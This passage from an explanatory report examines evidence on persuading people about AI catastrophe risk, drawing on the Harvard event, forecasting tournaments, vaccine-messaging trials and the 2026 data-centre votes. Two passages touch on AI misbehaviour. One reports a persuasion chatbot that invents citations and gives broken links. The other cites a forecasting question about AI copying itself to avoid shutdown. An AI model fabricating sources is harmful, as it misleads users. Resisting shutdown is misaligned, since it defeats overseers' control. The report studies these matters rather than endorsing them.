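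These results suggest that a campaigner who can't hold thousands of conversations can do almost as well with one good message that answers people's objections. They don't show that facts would also change beliefs about AI catastrophe. Most popular conspiracy theories conflict with known facts, which an AI model can look up and present. Nobody has comparable facts that would settle how likely an AI catastrophe is.

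No randomised trial appears to have tested conversations about AI catastrophe. A forum post, *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), presents a chatbot that argues that AI could kill everyone. The evidence that it works consists of ratings from users who chose to leave one, and its maker concedes that these users may not be typical. One critic reported that the chatbot had cited a figure that wasn't in the paper it named and had given broken links. The maker replied that the chatbot does invent such details, but that users rarely ask it about surveys and its inventions don't favour its own case. Even so, a reader who finds one false citation has good reason to distrust the rest.

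### The Harvard event

The fullest account of a long argument about AI comes from the event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, summarising the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written. Kestin and Soares then talked for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. For example, he asked whether today's AI models might be easier to align than earlier kinds because they learn from human writing.

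Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, 61% chose the same range each time, and the mean, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the shift look larger than it was.

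The shift depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people, and the mean would shift by about −4 points if each of them moved down one step. Kestin and Soares call this evidence weak. The other groups show a clearer pattern, but people rated their own familiarity, and only after the event. Someone who had just been struck by the argument might have decided that they hadn't known much about it before.

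The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers' confidence rose most. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

There is little reason to expect the same shift in the general public. The people who came had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The question was also conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded. Someone who answers 70% on that assumption, but thinks there is an even chance that governments step in and cut the risk to 10%, has an overall estimate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

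Soares, the main speaker, also co-wrote the analysis, and his co-author moderated the discussion. They list most of these limits, and nothing suggests they misreported the answers. But the audience heard the objections from a moderator rather than from an opponent who believed them. A recording of the event is public, so an outside team could repeat the test and add the control group it lacked.

There is also no sign that spending an hour on the arguments raises estimates more than reading an article. In the Existential Risk Observatory's survey, people who read one article or watched one video raised their estimates by about as much on average, though they were a very different audience.

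### When months of argument change little

Participants in the 2022 tournament had much longer to persuade one another. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters took part from June to October. The organisers offered money both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments. Yet Karger and colleagues report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's forecasts, and that at the end the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

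In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with people who disagreed even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts suggested by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

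The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. The organisers had chosen participants who strongly disagreed, and groups chosen for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started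 from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the result was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups' median members. The two groups were closer on the risk of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

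### Why newcomers move and committed people don't

People may be responding sensibly in both cases, because an argument should change a person's estimate only the first time they take it into account. Suppose a talk should double the odds of catastrophe for anyone who hasn't heard its argument. Marta, a newcomer at 50% (odds of 1 to 1), should go to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Viktor also says 50%, but he read the book last year and has already taken the argument into account, so his estimate shouldn't change. Ines, a sceptic at 0.1% who has never heard the argument, should go to 0.2%. On the Harvard form, Marta would move up one range, while Viktor and Ines would appear not to have moved.

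The same arithmetic makes the result of the adversarial collaboration less surprising. The sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so the two groups' odds changed by similar proportions, though the sceptics' estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points and the concerned group's by 5. A sceptic at 0.1% would have to multiply their odds by 250 to reach 20%, and few arguments about the distant future deserve that much weight.

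However, if hearing the argument raised estimates permanently, the Harvard attendees who had already heard a lot about it should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they didn't. They may have met good counterarguments, or the effect may fade, as most of it did within a month in Hackenburg's experiments. The newcomers who came may also have been unusually worried to begin with.

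Committed people can change their minds when they encounter facts they can't easily dismiss. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, even the strongest believers in a conspiracy theory changed their views. The number of counterarguments people had already heard made no difference, but those who thought those counterarguments were weak changed their views less. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 study by the same researchers, used conversations averaging only 8.4 minutes, and MIT Sloan reports that the effect lasted two months.

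Appeals to values may work less well. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political stance. Moderates seemed the most convinced, while people with more extreme views sometimes became firmer in them. This finding comes from reading the conversations, so it is tentative and needs further testing.

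The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration likewise said that chains of theoretical reasoning didn't persuade them, but that they expected to change their estimates if AI showed dangerous abilities in the real world. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably showed such abilities. Asking the same eleven people again would show whether their estimates have changed as they expected.

A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would first use a short quiz to measure how well people know the arguments. They would measure knowledge of AI separately, because Field found that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. They would then randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues catastrophe is likely, one that argues it is unlikely, or one that talks about travel. *DeliberationBench* (2026) used a travel chat as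 its control because half of its topics concerned AI chatbots, and talking to a chatbot about anything can change what people think of AI.

The answer form should let people write "1 in 1,000", so that a change like Ines's is recorded, and the researchers should ask again a month later. If newcomers move towards whichever case they hear, the rise at Harvard reflects the argument's novelty more than its strength. If committed people ignore familiar arguments but respond to a recent incident they hadn't heard of, they have probably already taken the arguments into account. If they accept new evidence only when it supports their view, they are defending a position.

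## From changed beliefs to action, and how far pandemic results apply to AI

Trials from the pandemic show how much of a message's effect disappears between seeing it and acting on it.

### Losses along the way

*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) analysed 819 randomised trials of COVID-19 vaccine advertisements. Between December 2020 and November 2021, 174 health organisations ran the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, spending $39.4 million and reaching 2.1 billion people. Meta, which owns both platforms, randomly chose which users would see an advertisement, then asked some people in each group a survey question.

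On average, the advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from about 55.7%. Across 2.1 billion people, that is about 11.6 million more favourable answers, at $3.41 each. The size of the effect varied by question.

| Question | Favourable answers at baseline | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Do you know where to get the vaccine? | 57.5% | +1.23 |
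| Would people whose opinion you value approve? | 55.6% | +0.81 |
| Is the vaccine safe? | 50.1% | +0.62 |
| Is it effective? | 50.5% | +0.45 |
| Is it important? | 67.2% | +0.43 |
| Is the advertiser a trustworthy source? | 36.5% | +0.12 |
| How likely are you to get vaccinated? | 51.7% | +0.10 |

The advertisements had their largest effect on whether people knew where to go, and their smallest on whether people said they would go. The effects on trust, willingness and beliefs about effectiveness were too small to distinguish from zero. Only 40 trials measured willingness, so the true effect on it could be anywhere from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.9.

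No single trial could have shown this, because a typical one collected about 1,900 answers and could reliably detect only effects of about six points or more, roughly ten times the average effect. At the 10% significance level, 99 of the 819 trials found an effect, when chance alone would produce about 82. A health agency that ran one trial therefore learned almost nothing about whether its advertisement worked.

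Athey and colleagues also estimate that each extra vaccination cost $5.68, but they had no vaccination records for the people in the trials. Across US counties, each additional favourable answer was associated with about 0.6 additional vaccinations, so they divided the $3.41 cost of each additional favourable answer by 0.6. This assumes that an answer changed by an advertisement predicts vaccination as well as an answer someone would have given anyway. Counties with more favourable answers also differ in age, politics and access to clinics, so the assumption is doubtful. The same calculation using only the willingness question gives about $29 per vaccination. Meta, which sells the advertisements, paid for part of the research.

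Effects also shrank from recall to belief in five Mexican campaigns. According to *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, the most memorable campaign raised the share of people who recalled an advertisement by 11.6 points. Belief that vaccination is important rose by 1.4 to 3.2 points in three campaigns, and belief that the vaccines work rose by at most 1.1 points. Worry about side effects did not clearly change.

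Other teams tested whether campaigns changed what people did. UNICEF's Facebook campaigns in Ukraine, India and Pakistan reached more than 110 million users and drew 2.9 million clicks. In Ukraine, half the provinces got five weeks of the campaign and half got ten. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* reports no effect on the share of people vaccinated there. Doctors and nurses in the United States recorded short videos asking people to stay home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* reports that people in counties with heavier advertising travelled about one percentage point less in the three days before each holiday. The share who left home on the holiday itself did not change.

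People also don't always do what they intend. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 8,286 Swedes aged 18 to 49 and then checked the national vaccination register. In the control group, 83.2% said they would get vaccinated within 30 days, and 71.6% did. So at least about one in seven of those who intended to get vaccinated in that time didn't.

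Some participants had to write down arguments that would convince someone else to get vaccinated. This raised their own intentions to get vaccinated by 2.7 points but vaccinations by only 1.3 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A payment of about $24 raised vaccinations by 4.2 points without giving people any new information about the vaccine. The Czech charts of doctors' opinions raised vaccination by about four points, which looks unusual beside these results.

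### Why reminders worked

In early 2021, a hospital network in Los Angeles invited its older and higher-risk patients to get vaccinated. In *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021) randomly chose four-fifths of the 93,354 patients who hadn't yet booked and sent them a text message with a booking link, usually on the working day after the invitation. Among patients who weren't sent the message, 13.9% got a first dose from the network within four weeks, and the message raised that by 3.6 percentage points. Some of the additional patients would otherwise have been vaccinated elsewhere, so the gain was smaller when counting vaccinations at any location, at 2.1 points on a base of 31.9%.

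The basic text contained no argument for vaccination. Some versions linked to a two-minute video about the disease and the vaccine, but adding the link had no detectable effect on vaccinations, and fewer than 21% of patients watched the video. When Dai and colleagues made people in an online experiment watch it, their stated interest in the vaccine rose slightly. Telling patients to "claim your dose" raised the vaccination rate by 1.1 percentage points but had no detectable effect on stated intentions online, so a team that chose between the two messages by asking people about their intentions would have picked the video.

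A reminder can increase vaccinations without persuading anyone. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients want the vaccine and 30% of those get it within a month, which makes 180 vaccinations. A message that persuades 20 more people to want it raises the total to 620 × 0.30 = 186, a gain of six. A reminder that changes no one's opinion but raises the share who follow through from 30% to 36% produces 600 × 0.36 = 216, a gain of 36. Reminders can help most when many people already want to do something but haven't yet done it. Consistent with this, Dai and colleagues found a larger effect among patients who had recently had a flu vaccine.

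Katherine Milkman of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues tested reminders on a much larger scale. In *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021), 19 kinds of text message sent before a doctor's appointment raised flu vaccination by an average of 5% among 47,306 patients. The most effective message told patients that a shot was reserved for them. The team then sent 22 kinds of reminder to Walmart pharmacy customers. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* reports that these raised vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points over three months, and according to *A guide to megastudies*, all 22 worked better than sending no reminder.

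The largest trial covered 3.66 million customers of another pharmacy chain who had already received their first course of COVID-19 vaccine. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, found that reminders raised booster uptake within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points, a relative increase of 21%. A plain reminder added 1.01 points, compared with 0.95 for one with links to facts about boosters and 0.97 for one with a free taxi ride. Behavioural scientists and laypeople had both predicted that the ride would do better than the other reminders. Their mistake is a reason to distrust both specialists' and laypeople's guesses about which AI message will work.

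Reminders also have limits. *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* (Patel, Fogel and colleagues, 2022) tested them on employees of a health system whose vaccination policy had a deadline. After two weeks, the vaccination rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the group that got reminders, but after four weeks, near the deadline, the difference had disappeared. In Sweden, where most people were already getting vaccinated promptly, reminders had no detectable effect.

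The same arithmetic suggests a different approach for AI campaigns, focused on getting existing supporters to act. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. If 1% of supporters wrote to their legislator about it, a group of 1,000 Americans would send about 8.6 letters. Winning over half of the 140 who don't support the rule would raise the total to 9.3. Getting 2% of the existing supporters to write, without persuading anyone new, would raise it to about 17.

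A message that says "the committee votes on Thursday, and this is your senator's number" might do that. No published trial appears to have tested such a message about AI. It would need a vote to refer to, and it might do worse than the pharmacy texts because the sender would be a stranger. The 2021 trial found that texts did better when they resembled what patients expected to hear from their doctor.

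### What counts as behaviour for AI

For AI, the nearest equivalents of getting vaccinated are supporting a rule, contacting an official and voting. Support is the easiest to measure, but it is only an opinion, and at 86% it has little room to rise. People can also support a rule while caring little about the issue. In surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, covering about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't treat an issue as important, officials and interest groups settle it without the public.

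Contacting an official takes effort, so it is better evidence that someone cares than a survey answer is. Researchers can observe it by offering participants a letter to sign at the end of a survey. But few people will sign, so the experiment has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share who sign, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group.

Internet searches are another kind of behaviour, though a much weaker one than writing a letter. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement by AI scientists and the international summit that followed it. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Those reports may have caused the rise in searches, but there was no control group.

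Voting is the most consequential of these acts, and on 3 November 2026 Americans voted on whether to restrict data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) relays CNBC's count of 41 such local measures in ten states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. In Ohio, Granville and Piqua banned all data centres, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

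Opponents' stated reasons were local. Trapnell lists data centres' demand for water and electricity, their land use, and noise from their cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the speed of construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

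These votes are the clearest case so far of people acting against the expansion of AI, but they are poor evidence of concern about catastrophe. Some voters may have been worried about extinction, but a town's ban would do little to reduce that risk because it mostly sends the data centre somewhere else. It does offer direct protection to someone worried about an electricity bill. The votes fit Trippenbach's finding that people respond to concrete harms, although that test didn't include data centres.

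The towns that voted were not a random sample, since such measures probably reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. But opposition in Ohio does seem to extend beyond those towns. Trapnell reports an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats who campaigned on reining in data centres swept races for Congress and governor. Those wins are weaker evidence of opposition, because people also choose candidates for their party and their positions on other issues.

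In the next round of measures, campaigners could run a proper trial by randomly assigning a town's voting districts to receive leaflets about electricity bills, leaflets about AI catastrophe, or no leaflets. Individual votes are secret, but officials publish the totals for each district, so researchers could measure how each district voted, much as they can use a vaccination register to check who got vaccinated.

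### What made the pandemic messages work

Many governments used recommendations that 42 academics published in April 2020 for influencing behaviour in the pandemic. *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19* (Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues, 2023) later checked 19 of the claims against 747 articles. Two teams, one that included the original academics and one that was independent, found evidence on 18 claims and support for 16, mostly with small effects.

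This record is less impressive for messages than it sounds. Some of the claims were predictions, for example that political polarisation would hamper the response. Researchers had also studied many of the 18 only in surveys or limited laboratory settings (13 according to the paper's text, ten according to its tables). Five of the claims concerned a kind of message or messenger that researchers had tested in the field:

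- Health messages from trusted local, religious or community leaders had a medium effect.
- Preparing people for misinformation before they met it also had a medium effect.
- Appeals to social consensus or scientific norms had small effects online, which a field study did not reproduce.
- Messages about the benefits to the recipient had no overall effect.
- Messages about protecting others had none either.

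Even in the pandemic, messages often failed outside the laboratory, so there is at least as much reason to doubt that an AI message that works in an online survey will work elsewhere. The pandemic messages that did work were also helped by circumstances. The table compares five of those circumstances with the situation for AI in late 2026. No trial has varied them one at a time, so their importance is inferred by comparing trials.

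| Condition | COVID-19 | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A personal protective act | Getting vaccinated, staying at home | Not met. People can only press governments and companies to act. |
| Feedback within weeks | Case counts rose and fell within weeks | Partly met. Accidents give hints, but a catastrophe averted is invisible. |
| Broad expert agreement | 89% of the Czech doctors surveyed trusted the vaccines | Met on whether researchers should be concerned (78%), not on the probability. |
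| An outcome that researchers can count | Vaccination records | Partly met. They can count letters and votes, but nobody can count the change in risk. |
| A recognised official source | Health agencies, family doctors | Mostly not met. Some governments have institutes that test AI models, but these don't advise individuals. |

Whether people have an action they can take themselves matters most, because reminders depend on it entirely. *Effect of Targeted Behavioral Science Messages on COVID-19 Vaccination Registration* reports that one more email more than doubled registrations over three days among health workers who had already received a great deal of vaccine promotion. The paper attributes this to inertia, competing demands on attention and awkward booking procedures, explanations that apply only when people have something to book.

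Quick feedback probably helped researchers more than it helped the public. Researchers testing the holiday videos could count infections in the two weeks beginning five days after each holiday and learn within a month whether the videos had protected anyone. An AI campaigner can quickly find out whether people signed a letter, but may never learn whether the letter made anyone safer.

Each kind of message relies on some of these conditions more than others.

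| Kind of message | What it relies on | Does AI meet that condition now? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experts who agree | Broad expert agreement | Yes for concern, no for a probability |
| Experts' numerical estimates | Broad agreement, and an act that still helps | No |
| Open account of uncertainty or drawbacks | A source that people recognise | Rarely |
| Endorsement | A source that the audience trusts | Yes for party leaders, mostly no for officials |
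| Frightening message | A protective act that works | Only through collective action |
| Lesson on exponential growth | A quantity that people can count | For the length of tasks AI can do, not for danger |
| Conversation that answers objections | Facts on which experts agree | For how AI works, not for how likely catastrophe is |
| Reminder | An act that people can take now | Only when a vote or decision is due |
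| Warning about bills, jobs or children | Harm that people can already see | Yes, but for those harms |

Some of these entries could change quickly. If Congress scheduled a vote on an AI safety bill, campaigners would have a specific action to remind people to take, at least until the vote. If a government created an agency that published regular warnings about AI, the public might come to recognise it as they do a health agency, although party loyalty could divide opinion about it too. Agreement on the probability of extinction is much less likely, since months of paid debate between sceptics and concerned experts barely changed either side's views.

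The drop-off between changed beliefs and action, by contrast, probably applies in full to AI. It comes from limited attention and the effort of acting, neither of which is specific to vaccines. It may well be larger for AI, because a vaccinated person gains protection at once, whereas someone who writes to a legislator gains it only if the legislator acts, the vote passes and the resulting rule works.

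### What would count as success

Vaccine campaigners had a clear goal. Clinical trials had shown that the vaccines prevented disease, so more vaccinations meant a better result for most adults. But nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so a message that raises people's estimates could make those estimates more or less accurate.

One way to judge a message is by whether it brings the public's estimates closer to the experts'. This is easy to measure, but the result depends on which experts researchers choose. In 2022, the public put the risk of AI extinction at 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3%, so a message that raised the public's estimate to 3% would move it closer to the specialists but further from the superforecasters. The standard works better for a deadly or very costly accident by 2050, which experts and superforecasters both consider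 much more likely than the public does. Even then, everyone could agree and be wrong, as most forecasters were about the speed of AI progress.

A message can also be judged by whether people reason better after it, whatever estimate they reach. Some tests of this don't require knowing the true probability. A person's estimate of extinction from AI should not exceed their estimate of extinction from all causes. Their estimate should also be about the same whether they give it as a percentage or as odds. The public's answers in 2022 failed this test by a wide margin, and a message that narrowed the gap between the two formats would have helped people work out what they think, even if their estimates went down.

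Better reasoning doesn't always lead people to agree, though. The sceptics and concerned experts in the 2023 project understood one another's arguments and still disagreed. People's beliefs can also be consistent with one another but false.

A more practical standard is whether people's views on policy fit their own estimates of the risk. Suppose Farid would pay $1,000 to lower his chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Two policies would each cut the chance of AI extinction by a tenth. A safety rule would cost him $1,000, and a long pause in AI development would cost him $10,000, mostly because AI's benefits would arrive later. If he thinks the chance of extinction is 5%, either policy lowers his risk by 0.5 percentage points, or 50 in 10,000, which is worth $50,000 to him.

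| Farid's estimate of AI extinction | Value of the cut to him | $1,000 rule | $10,000 pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (AI researchers in 2023, including permanent loss of control) | $50,000 | Worth it | Worth it |
| 3% (tournament specialists) | $30,000 | Worth it | Worth it |
| 2% (public, asked for a percentage) | $20,000 | Worth it | Worth it |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $3,800 | Worth it | Not worth it |
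| 1 in 30 million (public, asked for odds) | 3 cents | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Farid can decide on the rule without knowing which experts are right, because the rule is worthwhile at any estimate above 0.1%. For the pause, the threshold is 1%, so the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters matters a great deal. A message that raised his estimate from 2% to 5% would change neither decision. A message that raised it from 0.5% to 1.5% would change his view of the pause, though the increase would look smaller in a survey.

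This standard's weak point is its assumption that each policy cuts the risk by a tenth. Nobody has evidence for that figure, and a campaigner or an AI company could shift Farid's decision by persuading him that the reduction is larger or smaller. The calculation also counts only his own life. If he cares about other people, counting their lives too would strengthen the case for both policies.

Researchers could still apply the standard by asking people how likely they think catastrophe is, what they think a policy would achieve, what they would give up for it, and whether they support it. They could then test whether a message makes these answers more consistent with each other. They should also ask a few questions that have right answers, such as what share of AI experts say researchers should be concerned, or whether an ordinary data-centre ban also limits what AI models may do. The vaccine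 advertisements changed knowledge more than any other outcome, and knowledge is the only outcome for which people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could agree that a higher score is better.
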